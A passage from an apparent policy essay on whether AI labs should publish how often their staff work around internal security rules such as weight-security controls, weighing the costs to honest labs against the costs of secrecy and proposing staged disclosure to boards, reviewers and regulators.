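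Publishing the results could also hurt honest labs. A lab that interviews its staff and repairs its logs will probably find more workarounds than one that does neither, so it will look worse to customers and investors. This matters more to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are planning to sell shares to the public. Managers who expect press coverage may define workarounds more narrowly or approve more exceptions, and staff may admit less if they think their answers could damage the company.

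Secrecy also leaves outsiders with only the lab's word that its rules work. Chan, speaking about the safety of models rather than access to weights, said that "we can't trust them completely". Labs do sometimes admit to breaking their own rules. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed several failures to follow its safety policy to the letter, including a set of model tests that it completed three days late. Those failures were much less sensitive than a gap in weight security, but compliance rates can be published even for sensitive work, as the US government does for the FBI's searches of secret surveillance data.

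The objections to publishing the results are strongest in the first year, when the estimate is uncertain and the lab has had little time to fix the problems it found. The lab could reasonably give the full results to its board, the outside reviewer and any regulator entitled to them, and publish only the method and the reviewer's opinion. After a second year, it could also publish a rounded rate and say whether the rate had changed, if the reviewer agrees that this would not help an attacker.
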